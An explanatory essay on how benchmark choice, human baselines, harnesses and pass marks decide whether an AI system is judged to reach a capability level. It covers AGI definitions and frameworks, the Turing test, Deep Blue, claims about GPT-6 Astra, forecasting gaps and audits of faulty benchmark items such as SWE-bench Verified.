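# How the choice of benchmarks and human comparisons decides whether an AI system is judged to have reached a capability level

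## What it means to say that an AI system has reached a capability level

Developers, journalists and regulators often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people. They might call it "human-level" at translation, "expert-level" at law, or as good as a trained virologist at planning laboratory work. Each phrase names a *capability level*, a degree of ability that someone claims the system has reached. The broadest such claim is that a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people who use the term take to mean a machine that can match people across most intellectual work.

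Evaluators infer an ability, in a machine or a person, from a score such as the number of questions answered correctly, because they can't observe the ability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present such scores as direct measurements of capability, even though anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already relies on some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

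Judging whether an AI system has reached a capability level involves seven steps. Someone defines the level, picks tasks to represent it, picks the people to compare the system with, sets the conditions under which the system runs, scores its answers, sets a pass mark and announces a verdict. A different choice at any of the first six steps can change the verdict even if the system stays the same.

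### The links and their vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to say that its language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads contracts as well as a person does. Its staff write 100 multiple-choice questions, each giving a clause and asking whether it allows a certain act.

The ability that a claim attributes to a system is the *construct*, as distinct from the score. Here the construct is skill at reading contracts, but the company sees only 100 answers. The contract test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems, since any rival model can answer the same 100 questions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because everyone faces the same test set and running it again costs little. The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben shows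 how little a score establishes by itself in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). Freiesleben takes the item "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", gives the answer 21 an error of 0 and every other answer an error of 1, and averages the errors over many such items. Calculating the average takes only simple arithmetic, but concluding that "this system can continue sequences" requires separate evidence, as does the much broader conclusion that "this system can reason".

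*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The contract test would have low construct validity if the correct option were usually the longest, because a system could score well without reading the clause. A test can also cover too little of the ability, as this one would if every clause came from a lease.

Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If five rival models all get 98 or 99 of the contract questions right, their ranking is almost meaningless. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce abusive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of OpenAI's GPT, but researchers were still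 using it after 2024. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data, as when someone posts the contract questions with their answers on a forum and the next model trains on that page. Contamination can be mistaken for progress. The same paper compares the scores of models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with those of models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The newer models scored markedly higher on the harder exam, but it is impossible to tell from the total scores alone whether the models became more able or the questions leaked.

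A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. If 40 law graduates take the contract test and average 75, then 75 is the baseline for law graduates only.

The running conditions include the harness and elicitation. A *harness* is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and the information it receives at each step. One harness might give the model a single clause, while another lets it search the whole contract. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a system's best performance. The company might try twenty ways of wording the instructions, or have the model answer each question five times and keep the most common answer.

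Jo and Wilson's formula explains why these conditions matter so much. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examining people, treats an observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus a random error $\epsilon$:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability, so enough repetition removes it. For AI systems Jo and Wilson write something longer for the score on each item $i$:

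$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the shift from the wording of the question, $r(h)$ the shift from settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and $g(c)$ the shift from context such as standing instructions. If an evaluator holds the settings and context fixed, repeating the test does not remove their effect. A thousand runs with the same instructions will give a stable but wrong score if those instructions happen to skew the results, and a poor harness can cause the same error.

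A benchmark score depends on how the answers are turned into a number, and plain averaging is only one way to do it. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many adaptive exams, weighs questions by how difficult they are and how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones, so two systems with the same number of right answers can receive different ability estimates. The scoring rule matters even more when the work is more open-ended than multiple choice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines benchmarks on which AI agents carry out tasks with software, such as operating a computer or repairing code. For five widely used configurations, it finds no assessment of the scoring step that its statistical model could use. It concludes that scoring 82 percent on one of them does not show that an agent has 82 percent of the intended capability.

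The *pass mark* is the score at which the level counts as reached, such as the law graduates' average. When a rule, contract or safety policy attaches a consequence to reaching a level, that level becomes a *capability threshold*. For example, an insurer might agree to cover the model's contract reviews once it matches law graduates.

### One system, six comparisons

Suppose the model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly in the harness that shows it one clause at a time, and 82 in the harness that lets it search the whole contract. Lay people average 55, law graduates 75 and contract specialists 90. The pass mark is the average score of whichever group the company chooses.

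| Compared with | Group's average | One-clause harness (70) | Search harness (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 55 | 15 above: supports "human-level" | 27 above: supports it |
| Law graduates | 75 | 5 below: does not | 7 above: supports it |
| Specialists | 90 | 20 below: does not | 8 below: does not |

Three of the six comparisons support calling the model "human-level". It reaches that level against lay people in both harnesses, against law graduates in only one, and against specialists in neither. A company could truthfully announce that the model beats people at reading contracts, and a critic could truthfully reply that it falls short of a law graduate, based on the same model and the same 100 questions.

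Which harness should count depends on the claim. If the company sells the model with the search tool, the relevant score is 82 rather than 70, because no customer will use the model without the tool. An evaluator worried about what the model could do at its best would also start from 82, and ask whether a better harness might raise it to 90. But if the graduates saw only one clause at a time, the comparison is between a system with a search tool and people without one, and the graduates might also score higher than 75 if they could search.

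The scores in the table are also uncertain. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, about 4.6 points at 70 percent and 3.8 points at 82. The 95 percent ranges are 61 to 79 and about 74.5 to 89.5. Both contain the graduates' 75, so neither comparison with graduates is conclusive. This calculation treats the human averages as exact, which they are not, and comparing the model and the graduates question by question could narrow the range. The model's advantage over lay people holds in both harnesses despite this uncertainty.

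The pass mark can affect the verdict as much as the harness does. If the company defines "expert-level" in the small print as nine tenths of the specialists' average, which is not an absurd definition, the bar drops from 90 to 81. The model's score of 82 then counts as "expert-level" rather than "below the experts", although its answers are the same.

### How far a score carries

Suppose the company settles all of this and announces that its model reads contracts as well as a law graduate. Buyers will assume the model can do more than that. Freiesleben warns that people interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and so expect the related abilities a person would have. A law graduate who does well on the test can probably also notice that a clause is missing, but the test didn't measure whether the model can.

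One remedy comes from educational testing, where many theorists treat validity as a property of a conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure for AI, in which evaluators write down the exact conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would hold, examine the evidence for those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The conclusion that a model will do about as well on further questions of the same type needs only modest evidence, while the conclusion that it can replace a junior lawyer needs a great deal, most of which no multiple-choice test can supply.

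More questions of the same type would not close that gap, because any set of observations fits several generalisations. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A high score on legal questions fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. The three descriptions imply the same results on every test item but different results on a request that requires looking up current law.

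Reynolds also discusses testing theorist Michael Kane's principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. The principle assumes that the links connect, but in AI they often do not, because different people produce the evidence for different purposes. One team might test a bare model on supplied texts while another studies lawyers who check the output of a finished product. Each study can be sound without the first supporting the second. Reynolds gives a real example of legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations), basing the claim on how they had built the tools. Magesh and colleagues later tested such tools in a preregistered study and found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

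### Turing's substitution and the chess precedent

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced a question about ability with a comparison against people. He started from the question "Can machines think?" but declined to settle it by the common use of the words, since that would make the answer a matter for an opinion poll. Instead, he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. The rate at which the man deceives the interrogator is therefore both the human baseline and the pass mark.

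In an earlier version of the game, which used chess, Turing specified that the human contestant should be "a rather poor" player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that he did so because a weak player relies more on searching through possible moves, as the machine does, and so is harder to tell apart from it. Whatever Turing's reason, his choice of player set the difficulty of the test. Chollet objects that the 1950 game leaves the measuring to unreliable judges who have no clear definition to work from, and says Turing meant it as a device in a philosophical argument. Later experimenters have still run it with chatbots.

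For much of AI's history, chess was the favourite comparison. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces how it gained that position. People had long regarded chess as a summit of human intellect and took skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon held that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess also had practical advantages, including a rating system that scored every serious player and so gave programmers a ready-made human baseline.

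On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games. Even the narrow claim that the machine was the better player was open to doubt. Ensmenger notes that six games against one opponent were too few to earn Deep Blue a rating, and IBM dismantled it straight afterwards. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts that Kasparov objected to the conditions, arguing that he should have had access to Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him, though none of the preparation aimed at him came up in play.

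Many observers concluded, however, that Deep Blue's play was not evidence of general intelligence, because it played only one game and relied on brute calculation, examining 200 million positions a second. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, in 1996. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, adding that he now realised it did not.

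Some AI researchers see this as moving the goalposts. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says that once AI techniques solve a problem, people decide that it never required intelligence and that its solution is "mere computer science". The historian Pamela McCorduck likewise observed that people responded to each success with "that's not thinking". The complaint has some merit, because a person who beat the world champion would be considered brilliant, and refusing a machine the same credit can look like prejudice.

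Chollet replies that the same result is different evidence in a person and in a machine. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it superbly must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for many other things. Deep Blue's engineers built the skill in directly. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had listed what chess involves, including planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. Chollet grants that chess involves these in humans, but a machine can bypass them all. On this account, Deep Blue's win showed the critics of 1997 that chess had been a poor sign of general ability in machines all along. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drew a similar lesson. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes his remark that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player,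 which he took as a measure of how little the field understood.

The evidence from chess favours Chollet, since neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge that went into it carried over to anything beyond similar board games. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

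But his argument that skill at a task proves nothing general, unless the task is itself to learn many new skills, lets critics dismiss almost any result after the fact, which renews the suspicion that they are moving the goalposts. Nearly half a century before the match, Shannon (1950) had written in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a machine that played skilfully would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanised thinking or to narrow their concept of thinking. The Fredkin Prize, set up in 1980, offered 100,000 dollars for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. Its terms named a task, a human opponent and a pass mark, and did not mention intelligence. It was easy to check whether Deep Blue had met those terms, even though people could argue for years about whether it had reached the core of human intellect.

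## Stating the level before testing for it

The terms of the Fredkin Prize were easy to check because they concerned a single game. A definition of AGI has to cover a wide range of tasks, and researchers disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with and how much weakness to allow. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, since they could discuss almost any topic and take on many kinds of task. Under one of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), only a machine that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill is AGI. A chatbot could easily meet the first standard and fall far short of the second.

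### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to put the competing definitions of AGI on one scale. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Each level has a narrow version, for systems with a clearly defined job, and a general version, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also placed some earlier definitions of AGI on the scale.

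| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | Definitions of AGI that fit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | |
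| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | OpenAI |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | |

The comparison here is with adults who already have the skill. For example, a system's written English counts as Competent only if it matches that of the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A general rating requires the system to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but rated it Emerging AGI overall because it was weaker at most other tasks.

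"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark for settling a system's level, and it leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. According to the paper, that share would probably be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. Yet the paper also says an evaluator can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A critic who finds a few embarrassing failures and a developer who counts the share of tasks passed could therefore both cite the paper and reach opposite verdicts.

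According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel found the grid's other dimension, generality, too crude because it classes systems only as narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### A score out of one hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reference human, the well-educated adult, and a much more definite test. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed such a person's "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built over more than a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

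| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but still got zero for memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information from recent experience. A patient with that deficit might be unable to hold down a job, although it lowers a system's total score by only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but because the points are added together, strength in mathematics can offset an inability to store memories.

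*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the published results with geometric means, which multiply the scores together and take a root. One zero then makes the whole result zero, so the paper substitutes a millionth for any zero. If $p_i$ is the fraction of the points that GPT-5 earned for ability $i$, the same method applied to the ten abilities in the table gives

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} p_i\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.15$$

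or 15 percent instead of 57. Substituting a hundredth instead of a millionth gives 39 percent. None of this changes the verdict, because a system needs full marks on everything to reach 100 under either rule. It does change how far away AGI appears to be, and headlines tend to report the distance.

Full marks are a demanding standard for a definition based on one educated person. The auditory tests include keeping a beat and judging music, so an educated person who is tone-deaf might lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues do say they mean abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. They also call their target human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, because the score does not measure specialised professional know-how or predict automation.

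Their evidence would come from adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people, which anyone can administer by hand and replace with better ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that this definition has a precise reference group and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass. It also notes that the wording does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

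### A profile with no total

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which has no total score. It divides cognition into perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in the earlier scheme from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for any of these, so the same model could look quite different under the new framework.

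Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that can't have been in its training data. They give a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. They then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost everyone in each. Even then, Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws a conclusion, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

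The sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a lower bar than the 2023 framework's comparison with skilled adults, even though both frameworks come from the same company and share several authors. A system that translates Japanese slightly worse than the median professional translator would fall short of Competent on the 2023 grid, but it would rank close to the top in a representative sample of British adults, very few of whom read Japanese.

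Nobody could complete such a profile when the framework appeared, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Learning quickly, or doing paid work

All three frameworks credit a system for what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, instead looks for systems that learn new skills efficiently. It follows Chollet in distrusting skill that, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it, a developer can obtain with enough training data.

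ARC Prize's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that counting the system's actions measures how much experience it needed, which a record of completed levels would not show. The human baseline is the median of the people who played the same levels. Under this definition, a system would provide strong evidence of generality if it learned many kinds of unfamiliar tasks with as little practice as people need. ARC Prize does not claim that one benchmark can provide that evidence.

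OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The reference humans are presumably the people who do the work now, but the charter doesn't specify whether a system must beat the average worker or the best. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid. Evidence of AGI under this definition would have to come from systems performing whole jobs across the economy, not from examinations.

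Morris and colleagues see an advantage in this definition because economic value gives researchers something to measure. But it leaves out abilities with no clear price, and it seems to require that people put the system to work. A law against AI doctors could therefore delay the point at which AGI counts as reached, without making any system less capable. Morris and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system could do the work. They also infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company probably did not mean to include physical labour, since including it would put AGI much further off.

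### The case that general intelligence is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They use a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and take the individual human as their reference. People credit one another with general intelligence based on conversation and problem solving, without examining one another's brains, and Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way.

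They reject four requirements that they think critics add without stating them. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master every task, since no person does. It also need not work like a human mind or surpass people, which would be superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. Johnson, writing for their university, describes the lowest as the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another team at the university had reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.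 Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the two lower tiers and that few humans meet the highest.

This makes GPT-5's zero for memory look much less damaging. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compared a model that can't recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and said that such deficits don't deprive a person of general intelligence. The comparison is a good argument against any definition that demands full marks, but a weaker one against ARC Prize's, because the patient had acquired a lifetime of knowledge through ordinary human learning before falling ill.

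Other philosophers thought the comment's definition shifted during the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines AGI by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Chen and colleagues had argued that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Story replied that such an alien might well be intelligent without having AGI as the comment defines it, since it would lack motor control. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection to the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The inconsistency Story found in the wording is real, but it weakens the verdict only slightly, because the definition asks for almost all cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks too.

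The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to relying on behaviour to judge intelligence. He argues that a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could handle any typed task without being intelligent. People infer intelligence in others partly because they know that another human produced the words, so judging a machine without considering how it produces them ignores relevant evidence. A traditional reply is that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant. He is right that intelligence isn't defined as giving good answers. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates, and the thought experiment does not show that any existing model resembles a look-up table. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the reasoning in Chen and colleagues' comment to functionalism,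 the theory that a mind is defined by what a system does.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, applied a similar idea directly to language models. Nobody has an explanation for human cognitive behaviour other than intelligence, but engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Vannacci holds that this known mechanism explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, had already said that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The letter's reasoning would also, awkwardly, make human intelligence unnecessary as an explanation if neuroscientists one day explained human speech completely.

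The most serious objections concern abilities that people have but that Chen and colleagues treat as optional in their comment. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues accept that models do not form independent goals, but liken them to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Conner found this reply far too quick. Elisa Freschi objected that models need an enormous amount of text compared with what a child hears. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a year. That is persuasive if the question is how well someone plays, but ARC Prize defines general intelligence by speed of learning, and by that definition the faster learner shows more general intelligence.

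Critics also point to failures outside examinations. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which introduces a reply he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, Marcus objects that claims like the comment's confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Isolated blunders are weaker evidence than they may seem, because, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, people differ widely in their cognitive abilities, and failing particular tasks shows a total lack of an ability only if that ability is all or nothing. Still, the comment gives no pass mark and says that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so it's hard to see what result, short of widespread failure at ordinary tasks, would count against its claim.

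### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

Executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia claimed that the model GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI or come close to it. In September 2026, AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither company's executive had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Its comparison of 10 September compares Astra with proposals that go back to Turing. The table below combines some of its entries with the definitions already discussed.

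| Test or definition | Evidence on Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | AGI Society cites earlier GPT models | No result for Astra itself |
| Lovelace Test: create something the designers can't account for | AGI Society cites earlier GPT models | No result for Astra itself |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels | Run, and ahead of people on most levels |
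| Ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | No success known to Marcus at the launch | Unmet |
| Levels of AGI | No agreed set of tasks | Can't be run yet |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Several faculties lacked good tests in March 2026 | Can't be run in full yet |
| OpenAI's charter | Scores on separate benchmarks, with no stated pass mark | Undecided |

Astra's best result is 99.9 percent on ARC Prize's test, which the foundation ran independently. With a different harness, the model scored 62.7 percent. The foundation cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI reports scores from 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The charter gives no way to turn such scores into a judgment about "most economically valuable work".

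AGI Society also raises a problem about which model's abilities count. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The other model's discovery therefore doesn't support the claim that Astra is an AGI. Conversations with earlier GPT models have the same limitation as evidence, although it would be surprising if Astra were much worse at conversation.

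The ten tasks come from a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AGI claims, made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Many adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or novel and learning an unfamiliar video game. Others need professional skill: writing accurate biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces a post in which Marcus says that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten when Astra appeared.

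Because the pass mark is eight, a system that managed all seven of the other tasks would still need to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-worthy discovery, which hardly any human has done. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and notes that Marcus had helped to develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI* before pointing to the bet instead. The objection is fair for the three prize-level tasks, but not for following a film. Marcus can reject the claim that AGI has arrived without relying on those three, if he is right that no system has yet managed any of the easier ones.

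Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used a much lower human standard. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count heavily under Morris and colleagues' criterion for ruling out AGI, but hardly at all for Chen and colleagues, who don't require mastery of every task.

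### How definitions move forecasts

These differences carry over into forecasts of AGI. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A reader who saw only the word "AGI" would conclude that the Metaculus forecasters and the Institute's respondents disagree by about two decades.

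They were forecasting very different events. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test and correctly answer at least 90 percent of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to. The same system must also reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The humans used for comparison are mostly students and ordinary people in conversation. The institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet all the Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do some of those jobs, such as accounting.

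Metaculus gives a rough sense of how much a definition matters, because it asks a similar crowd about a harder version. Its question on the "first general AI system" includes a longer, adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. The median forecast from about 1,900 people is October 2032, four years later than for the weaker version. By comparison, experts and superforecasters at the institute differed by three years when they used the same definition.

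Neither comparison explains the whole gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute's definition is much stricter than either Metaculus question, but its panel also differs from the volunteers on a public website and judged different conditions. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Dropping that assumption would push the dates later and widen the gap, since the remaining 20 percent covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The published medians aren't enough to determine how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

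## Choosing the benchmark

The Metaculus questions specify the tests a system has to pass. Most claims about capability don't, so whoever checks such a claim has to choose the tasks, and usually uses an existing benchmark. Its tasks might cover only part of the ability, its answer key might contain mistakes, or contamination or saturation might have made its scores uninformative. Even without these faults, a benchmark can rank systems by something other than the ability in its title.

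### Coverage

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how their makers had connected the test questions to the ability being measured. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, kept those that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 specialists answer the same set of questions about each one.

Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what their benchmarks were meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. About 41 percent included tasks invented for the test. In one such task, the model reads a fictional conversation and answers questions about what the speakers believe, as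 a proxy for understanding other minds.

The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and 12.3 percent of the papers drew that sample entirely from datasets already at hand. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Contestants can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a model's AIME score about how it would handle the same problems with large, awkward numbers, which language models struggle with.

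A test can also require skills that it isn't supposed to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, and a model that gets the right answer but misplaces a bracket can be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately, or letting the model try again, so that evaluators can distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

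Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are imprecise. When two specialists read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so a different specialist could easily have reached the opposite judgment on, for example, whether a definition is "contested". The review also doesn't cover papers published after 2024.

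### Errors in the items

Few users of a benchmark check its answer key, and existing audits have found many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It based this judgment on an audit of 138 problems, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

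The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4 percent of the 138 it examined and 16.4 percent of the full 500. The higher figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked those 138 problems for how often models failed them, and such a group is especially likely to include problems with faulty tests. The true share could be higher than 16.4 percent, since the other 362 problems were not in the sample. But a problem that models regularly solve probably doesn't have a test that rejects correct solutions, unless the models have memorised the original repair.

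Even 16.4 percent is enough to change the verdict on a model. A model that repaired every fault properly might score only about 84 percent, and an observer could easily mistake the missing 16 points for a limit on the model's ability. A score far above 84 percent would be suspicious, because the model would be passing tests that a correct repair often fails.

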